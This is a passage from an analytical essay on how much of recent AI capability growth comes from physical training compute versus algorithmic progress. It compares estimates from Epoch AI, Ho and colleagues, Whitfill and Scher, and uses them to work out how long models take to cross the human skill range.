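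Meta released two sizes of its Llama 2 model on the same day in 2023, which lets us estimate the effect of extra compute with methods held fixed. The larger model took about 10 times as much compute and scores 15 points higher. At 15 points per tenfold increase, tripling GPT-4's compute would add about 7 points. But o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4, so physical compute explains at most a third of the gain.

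One pair of models is weak evidence, especially since the 90% intervals on the two Llama scores are 12 and 16 points wide. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact slope. For physical compute to explain all of o3's gain, a tenfold increase would have to raise the score by at least 44 points. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew tenfold and the score rose only 11 points, even with two years of better methods.

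This counts strongly against dividing a fixed-algorithm width by physical growth. It also exposes a problem with observed-model widths, which are supposed to need only the physical rate. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by 0.2 OOM of compute. Dividing that by the reference rate of 0.65 OOM a year gives under four months, but the models were released 23 months apart. The method works only if c is the growth rate for the models that set the capability record, but Epoch AI's trend follows the largest training runs. Before 2023, the two rates were close enough that the difference mattered little.

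### What else could have driven progress

Physical training compute explains only part of the gain, but algorithms may not explain the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more compute when answering questions.

Better post-training counts as algorithmic progress. Run-time compute belongs to neither c nor a, because it is physical but training totals leave it out. Crediting algorithms with the whole unexplained gain therefore makes the estimate of a too high, at least for a forecast in which the compute used for each answer stays fixed.

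Better data is harder to classify. It counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, but Redwood Research argues that data from large human projects, such as hand-built tasks for reinforcement learning, behaves more like hardware. Companies can keep buying it, and it doesn't multiply the value of training compute the way a better method does. The part of a that comes from such data may therefore depend on spending.

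Developers may also have tuned their models to the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. All three give heavy weight to programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, forecasters should probably not assume the faster rate for a skill that computers can't check.

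OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If those experiments produced the better methods, compute seems to have been behind that progress too. But a compute width measures the size of training runs, and the same number of FLOP in a training run now achieves more. Dividing the width by the growth of physical compute alone would leave out that improvement.

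The pace has held since. The trend Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026 predicts a score of about 165 for early September, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166. Because the model's training compute has not been made public, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that score came from a larger run.

### If physical growth slows

The table shows how much more the choice of divisor matters as physical growth slows. It applies four physical growth rates to the reference width of 2 OOMs, with algorithmic progress held at 3 times a year.

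| Physical growth a year | Physical compute only | Effective compute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times (reference) | 3.1 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 3.5 times (Redwood Research's expectation) | 3.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 times (growth in chip sales) | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 times (illustration) | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |

These are sensitivity calculations, not forecasts. The 2.5 is the yearly growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. That growth was about 6 in 2023. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than chip sales as long as the leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing theirs through 2026, but thinks their growth could be tied more closely to total chip production within a few years.

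If physical compute grew 2 times a year instead of 4, the crossing would take twice as long on physical compute alone, but only about 40% longer with algorithms included. The 40% figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find better methods, slower hardware growth would eventually lower a as well, and the crossing would take longer than 2.6 years.

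## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress across many models

Epoch AI can estimate physical compute from chips and training days, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing the compute and performance of different models. A comparison of two models depends heavily on which two they pick, so the studies behind the usual figure of 3 times a year fit one equation to many models. The equation has terms for a model's resources and its date, and researchers calculate the rate of algorithmic progress from the fitted values.

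### First estimates, from image recognition

This approach began in computer vision. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold overall, halving every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times more efficient each year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that such a rate depends on the chosen target. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to matter less, but they might never reach a very hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything. They instead took published results on ImageNet, a standard image test, and fitted an equation that predicts a classifier's accuracy from its compute, training data and year.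 They estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every 9 months (95% interval 3.6 to 25 months), or multiplied it by 2.5 a year (1.4 to 10).

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why they find faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and re-implementing old models with modern software libraries hides the gains from better libraries. The first reason seems to explain little of the gap. They estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's 63%, halved every 7.7 months. The choice of target matters a lot at high accuracy, though, since the halving time at 88% is less than a month.

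Fitting one equation averages over all these targets. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular relationship between resources and performance that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Where the figure of 3 times a year comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They measured performance by loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law:

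L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite dataset, and the constants A, B, α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink.

The law describes one set of methods, so Ho and colleagues added time to it. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if the model and the dataset had grown. After t years,

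effective N = N × e^(pt)

effective D = D × e^(qt)

Here p and q are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Substituting these into the law gives the equation they fitted:

L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

They dropped E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and found that including it made little difference. They let A and B vary between tests but kept the growth rates and exponents the same.

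Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by e^(p + q) each year. In the main fit, p is about 0.06 (0.004/α, with α = 0.068) and q is about 0.90 (0.036/β, with β = 0.040). Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gives a median of 2.7.

The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on two sets of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank. The results came from about 200 papers and from the researchers' own tests of 25 models. For 231 of the models, they had the loss, date, parameter count and dataset size used in the equation. To keep a few papers from dominating the fit, they used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more.

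The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which is the source of the usual "3 times a year".

The estimate of total progress is much more certain than the estimates of its parts. Neither the parameter term nor the data term shows statistically significant progress by itself. When a resample gives a higher value for one, it gives a lower value for the other, and the sum stays positive. The study therefore can't show whether developers learned to use parameters better or data better, and it can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

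Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Correcting for differences in how models split text into tokens gave 8.0 months. Some versions let the exponents change over time, which would make the saving depend on the size of the training run. These versions predicted the losses almost as well, so the data can't rule out that dependence.

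"Algorithmic progress in language models" tested whether the pace of progress changed by allowing a different rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the other dates showed only small differences. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, improved models about as much as using 7 times the compute would have (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of average progress.

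Extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounted for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in OOMs, the same share as in the reference case. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The average rate may still be right for a two-year crossing of the human skill range, which needs far less extrapolation.

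### From loss to benchmarks

A largely different team, again led by Anson Ho, later repeated the exercise with test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve the problem that models from different years rarely take the same tests. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

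A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The constant s sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Overlap in the models tested on each benchmark puts all the models on a common scale, even those that share no benchmark. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, nearly all from 2023 or later. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of this measure. On the original scale, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier.

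The step to algorithmic progress uses a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the effect of more compute with methods held fixed, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues measured k within three families of Llama models and found an average of 0.168. Each family had four models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Using this slope, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. An old method would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 / 0.168)) to make up for a year's improvement.

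The slopes of the three families differ enough to change the estimate several-fold. The first Llama models give 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the statistical error in each, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no firm reason to exclude it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), a separate study of the same models, suggests one possible reason. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the extra compute went only into more parameters. A developer who also added data would probably get more from the same compute. If so, k is too low and 20 times a year is too high. The problem could affect any family whose sizes share a training set.

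Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| Method | Algorithmic progress a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Slope from Llama families, models with the best methods for their date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the best methods for their date | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
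| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | about 10 | 2 to 400 |

The 2.7 matches the 2024 result but only weakly supports it. A slope taken across all models mixes years, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues note this bias and prefer the family slopes. Their main analysis also leaves out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model and so seem to need less training compute than they really did. Including them lowers the estimate only from 6 to 5.

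### Do better algorithms go with larger training runs?

In the 2024 equation, every developer has the same algorithms at any given date. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction.

To keep the algebra short, he considers only the data term. Let ε be a developer's lead over the average methods of its year. The true relationship in logarithms is

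ln L = ln B − β ln D − βqt − βε

Researchers can't observe ε, so the fitted equation leaves out the last term. This biases the estimate of β if ε is correlated with dataset size, which can happen because developers choose that size after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the gain from their methods to the data and overestimates β. Since q is the yearly gain divided by β, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is then too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

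Either pattern is plausible. Strong engineering teams may be good at both collecting data and improving methods. But a developer with the best methods can release the leading model without a huge training run, while its rivals need scale to make up for weaker methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year looked like 16.5% when methods and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and like 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

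His rough estimate of the real error is much larger. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues found 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, algorithmic progress is about 9 times slower than they estimated. That factor applies to the logarithmic rate, so 2.7 times a year (0.43 OOM) would become about 1.1 times a year (0.05 OOM). The reference crossing would then take 2.9 years, only slightly less than the 3.1 years for physical compute alone.

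The comparison of exponents is weak evidence for this conclusion, which would nearly settle the question in favor of physical growth. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and says that the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of their models. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of this range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell a small exponent from a large one with these data. An earlier scaling study by OpenAI researchers also found a small exponent for compute, 0.048, close to the value of about 0.05 that Ho and colleagues found. The missing E term could also explain the small exponent, since a curve with no floor needs a smaller exponent to flatten out, but the exponents barely changed when Ho and colleagues put the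 term back.

The Rosetta Stone data allow a better check, because they contain one estimate that should have Whitfill's bias and another that should have less of it. The regression on compute and date, which should be biased in the same way as the 2024 equation, gives 20 times a year. Measuring the slope within model families, which keeps the developer and its methods fixed, gives 6 times a year. Selection therefore seems to make algorithmic progress look too fast, as Whitfill suspected, though on a logarithmic scale 20 is only about 1.7 times 6. The same correction would lower the 2024 figure from 2.7 to 1.8 times a year, the bottom of its interval, and lengthen the reference crossing from 1.8 to 2.2 years. This correction is rough because both Rosetta Stone estimates have very wide ranges, and the bias could be larger.

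Anson Ho accepts the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He also gives a wider interval for the 2024 result, 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated from updated data, and notes that Whitfill found a bug in the code that didn't change the numbers much.

As a remedy, Whitfill recommends experiments that deliberately vary compute or algorithms. Until larger experiments exist, slopes from model families are the nearest substitute.

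### Loss is not skill

The human skill range concerns tasks such as winning at Go or writing software, but the 2024 study measured only how well models predict text. It found that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a 10% drop could be from 20 tokens to 18. We can't infer from this how much the model has improved at other tasks.

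The unit matters less than it seems for measuring a rate, though. If skill depends only on loss, any method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss also halves the compute needed to reach the corresponding level of skill. The objection applies when a new method changes skill and loss by different amounts. For example, filtering the training text for mathematics may help a model solve equations without making it better at predicting Wikipedia.

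Whitfill and colleagues base their estimate on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rather than on loss. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which holds algorithms roughly fixed. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's compute was divided between parameters and data.

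The slope splits METR's trend into two parts, because

growth of task length = slope × (physical growth + algorithmic growth)

From this, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At the reference rate of physical compute growth, that estimate fits METR's 2019 to 2025 trend if ten times as much compute, with the same methods, lets models complete tasks a little under 3 times as long. The earlier regression of task length on training compute gave a factor of 5 for the same increase in compute, because its larger models also had better algorithms.

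This is useful evidence for a rate of several times a year on a measure closer to skill. It isn't fully independent of the benchmark studies, because the researchers inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores. Their direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The slope also seems to flatten slightly for the largest models. Epoch AI gives the result an interval of 2 to 40 times a year.

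### The missing post-training

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so their figure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and better fine-tuning. The two 2025 studies capture some of these gains because they use test results from finished models. But developers publish little about post-training compute, so neither study can separate the effect of better post-training methods from that of more compute.

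Separate estimates of the missing part are few and rough. Epoch AI's essay lists post-training techniques that each improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. It also lists a gain of about 10 times from early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, tests of science and mathematics, which is somewhat more than the transformer's gain of 7 times. Anthropic has published what it calls an informal estimate of 3 times per year, but gives no reasoning for it.

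A one-time gain has to be spread over a period before it can enter the formula. If reasoning models brought a tenfold gain and nothing comparable follows for two years, the gain averages 3.2 times a year. If nothing comparable follows for five years, it averages 1.6 times a year. Multiplied by the 2.7 times a year from pre-training, these give totals of 8.5 and 4.3 times a year. How often such gains occur therefore matters as much as their size, and there has been only one reasoning breakthrough to count.

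Ho's own best guess of 10 times a year includes post-training. It is a judgement based on the studies above and a few others, and he admits that it might change from one day to the next. He believes progress is rapid mainly because different methods all give estimates of at least several times a year. But the methods share much of their data and some of their weaknesses, such as uncertain compute figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

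Ho also gives a good reason to doubt that efficiency grew tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate would make its methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models, and some from methods that save more compute in larger runs. He isn't convinced that these explanations account for all of it.

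### Targeted benchmarks

If developers tune their models to well-known tests, the benchmark studies will overstate algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by dividing recent benchmarks into those that at least one leading developer had publicly reported and those that none had. They estimated each model's capability separately from 9 benchmarks of the first kind and 10 of the second. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the effect may be due to chance.

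Even a real difference would change the growth rate only if it had widened over time. If the full 0.12 had built up evenly over two and a half years, removing it would lower the central estimate from a factor of 6 a year to about 4.4. But the test can miss broader targeting, because heavy training on programming problems raises scores on both kinds of programming benchmark. Ho concludes that targeting should make us slightly more skeptical of fast progress, which seems about right for skills that resemble the tests, but the estimates could be much too high for other skills.

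### What the estimates do to the reference crossing

The table applies each rate to the reference width of 2 OOMs, with physical compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year. The ranges in brackets list the slowest progress first.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, reduced by Whitfill's factor of 9 | 1.1 | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, from loss | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.8 years (2.2 to 1.4) |
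| Whitfill and colleagues, from task length | 3.5 (2 to 40) | 1.7 years (2.1 to 0.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, from benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.4 years (3.1 to 0.9) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026, with post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.2 years (2.1 to 0.9) |

The crossing times differ much less than the rates. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 2.7 to 10 times a year shortens the crossing by less than eight months, because the formula uses logarithms and physical growth supplies 0.65 OOM a year in every row. The physical-only answer of 3.1 years would be roughly right only if the rate were close to 1. The lower end of the benchmark range and Whitfill's largest correction both allow such a rate, but the central estimates all give crossing times below two years.

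Much of the remaining uncertainty disappears if the width and the algorithmic rate come from the same data. For a gap of one unit on the Rosetta Stone scale, the slope from Llama 2 gives a width of 2.2 OOMs of compute and a 4-fold algorithmic improvement a year, so the crossing takes 1.7 years. The slope from Llama 3.1 gives 3.6 OOMs and a 20-fold improvement a year, so the crossing takes 1.9 years. The results are close because a lower slope makes both the width larger and the algorithmic rate faster, and the two effects nearly cancel. Combining the width from Llama 2 with the rate from Llama 3.1 would give 1.1 years, and the opposite combination would give 2.9.

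## Comparisons of models at the same capability level

The regressions behind the usual figure of 3× a year assume an equation that links compute, performance and time. Researchers can avoid most of that equation's assumptions by comparing models that reach the same score. They pick a benchmark score and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On a graph of compute against release date, these models form a falling line. If the first model to score 40 used 10²⁵ FLOP and another scored 40 a year later with 10²⁴, the line falls by 1 OOM (a factor of 10) a year.

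The slope measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Some estimates are far above a factor of 3 a year, and the best-known one would shorten the reference crossing from 1.8 years to about ten months.

### Sixty times a year

That estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, kept only those rated "confident" or "likely", and corrected a few that he believed were wrong. He measured capability with the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages scores on ten tests.

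Scher drew a line for every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 65. The line for 65 has only one model on it, so that level has no slope.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | OOMs a year | Factor a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11 | 8 |
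| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 6 | 0 |

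Scher set the weights by his own judgement of how much each level should count. The weighted mean is 1.76 OOMs a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves every two months. The median slope is much lower, at 1.21 OOMs a year, a factor of 16.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the line for a score of 45, which covers less than seven months and supplies 30% of the weighted mean. Without it, the mean would drop to a factor of about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Scher points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the score it got, not because algorithms improved tenfold in that week.

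Lines fitted to few models are especially sensitive to which models are included. Scher recalculated each slope after leaving out one model at a time. At a score of 20, where the line is fitted to eight models, the slope stayed between 0.9 and 1.5 OOMs a year. At a score of 10, with three models, it ranged from 0.06 to 7 OOMs a year.

The results also depend on which compute estimates are included. Using only the "confident" ones gives a median of 13× a year and a weighted mean of 47×. Using all of them, including speculative ones, raises the median to 70× and the weighted mean to 55×, but it also produces some absurd slopes. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million×, a year.

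Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the forum discussion that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were largely responsible for the results. He thought both developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them was weak evidence about catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still considered the method unreliable because the slopes varied so widely and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much.

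Shah also co-authored the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, which includes its own version of this comparison in an appendix, with a median of about 10 times a year. Scher thought the direct comparison should have been the main analysis, because the main analysis estimated the effect of compute from only 12 Llama models, fewer than the direct comparison used. That is a fair criticism of the main analysis, but a larger sample doesn't help much when a slope depends on two or three models.

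Scher and Shah ended up closer than their argument suggests. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah's forecast for the same date was about a thirteenth. The date has passed, and apparently no one has published a check. Shah added that such a forecast will tend to overstate true algorithmic progress, though he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

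### GPT-3's training budget, five years later

A comparison over a longer period gives a much lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Because the two models used similar compute but scored differently, Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into compute, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. It estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times over five years.

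GPT-3 applies all of its 175 billion parameters to each token, while gpt-oss-20b, according to OpenAI, applies only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. Both had the same compute budget, so the newer model could process almost 50 times as much text.

This estimate has errors in both directions. The GPT models used for the conversion came out in different years, so some of the gains it attributes to compute came from better methods, which makes algorithmic progress look too slow. Differences in training make algorithmic progress look too fast. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes both models as products of "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". GPT-3 had neither, and the training compute of gpt-oss-20b doesn't include that of any larger model it was distilled from.

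### What makes the lines so steep

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and needed 3% as much compute to train. On a graph of this kind, that looks like a more than 30-fold gain, even though DistilBERT couldn't have been trained without BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

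The saving for current language models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on the science test GPQA, and several OOMs less on the mathematics test MATH. This large difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the subject. For capabilities in general, the essay's guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

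Even a moderate one-time saving can account for most of the slope of a line that covers a short period. The line for a score of 40 covers less than eight months and falls by 1.22 OOMs a year. If developers saved a factor of 5 through distillation during those months, that would contribute about 1.1 OOMs a year. They can't repeat that saving on the same capability every eight months.

Scher deliberately includes distilled models, because existing models will by default help to train later ones. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but it means the result doesn't apply to a developer who has nobody to copy.

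Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the measured progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) separates distillation and expert-written data from efficiency itself, and casts doubt on whether training efficiency has grown exponentially. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, offers a counterexample from a single test, HellaSwag, which measures common-sense sentence completion. It compares families of models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and finds a compute saving of more than 10 times without distillation or synthetic data.

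Some of the fall in compute comes from training aimed at known tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Hardly any developers trained for such tasks in 2023, so old models score badly for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. This matters for the lines because developers of open models are more likely to publish the details needed to estimate training compute.

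Reasoning models also get higher scores by writing more tokens for each question. Scher checked his result against two of Alibaba's models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training compute, which is close to the reduction that a rate of 60 times a year predicts. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. The extra reasoning can't account for the whole reduction in training compute, because the two models were about equal on a different set of tests before post-training.

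Scher regards reasoning training as ordinary algorithmic progress, much like the switch to the transformer, and thinks the extra running cost is usually too small to matter. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability but no longer is. Shah's point seems stronger when estimating a crossing time, because a compute width measured in training FLOP doesn't include the compute used to generate answers.

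Gaps in the data can push the estimate up or down. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had certainly reached the lowest of these scores with less compute, so those lines start too high and fall too fast. Many closed models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. Including OpenAI's o1, which came before Grok 3, might have made Grok 3's line less steep, but Shah expects the absence of closed models to make the estimate too low overall.

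### Repeating a capability and reaching it first

Catch-up progress would equal progress at the frontier if compute requirements fell only because of better methods, and those methods saved the same factor at every level. But a follower can also train on the leader's outputs, and it knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to achieve it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within seven months, using about half the compute.

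The first developer to match the best humans at a skill has no stronger AI model to learn from. It can distill its own larger models into smaller, cheaper ones, but it has to train the larger ones first. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to reach a higher capability with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher doesn't claim that his rate applies to the frontier, and he mentions one reason why algorithms could matter more there. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the most capable models, matching the gain from a better method could take an enormous amount of compute. The frontier rate would then be hard to infer from catch-up, but that wouldn't show that 60 is correct.

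What the catch-up rate does help to estimate is the delay before a second developer reaches the same point. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and increases it by 4.5 times a year. With k as the catch-up rate in OOMs a year,

delay = 1 / (k + 0.65)

Assuming a tenfold compute gap, the delay is five months if catch-up runs at 60 times a year and almost eleven months if it runs at 3 times a year. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. A seven-month delay would imply catch-up at about 12 times a year. If the compute gap were threefold, 1.5 times a year would be enough, so estimating the rate from the delay requires better data on the followers' compute. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI finds an average delay of four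 months since January 2026.

The catch-up rate is the wrong divisor even for the follower. A developer that is always seven months behind the leader reaches both the bottom and the top of the human range seven months late, so it takes exactly as long as the leader to cross the range.

The table shows what happens to the reference crossing if someone uses these rates as the algorithmic term anyway.

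| Source of the rate | Factor a year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2 to 5 | 2.1 to 1.5 years |
| Shah's forecast | 13 | 1.1 years |
| MIRI, median slope | 16 | 1.1 years |
| Scher's overall view | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.0 year (2.1 to 0.7) |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 57 | 0.8 years |

The 0.8-year figure is also hard to reconcile with how fast the best models have improved. Between the two Llama 2 models, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If better methods were equivalent to 1.76 OOMs of extra compute a year, the top score should have risen by about 26 points a year even with no growth in physical compute. It has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The conversion is rough because it comes from one pair of models, but a tenfold increase in compute would have to add less than 9 points to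 remove the conflict.

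## Controlled training experiments: do the two growth rates add?

All the estimates of algorithmic progress so far come from models that different developers built for their own purposes. Methods, data and compute changed together, so researchers had to separate their effects afterwards. In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. They can measure how much compute an innovation saves, and whether it saves the same factor in small and large runs, as adding the two growth rates (g = c + a) assumes.

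Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho's 2024 study. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. They attribute most of the rest to two innovations that save more compute in larger runs. If they are right, part of what researchers have measured as a is an effect of c.

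### Removing one innovation at a time

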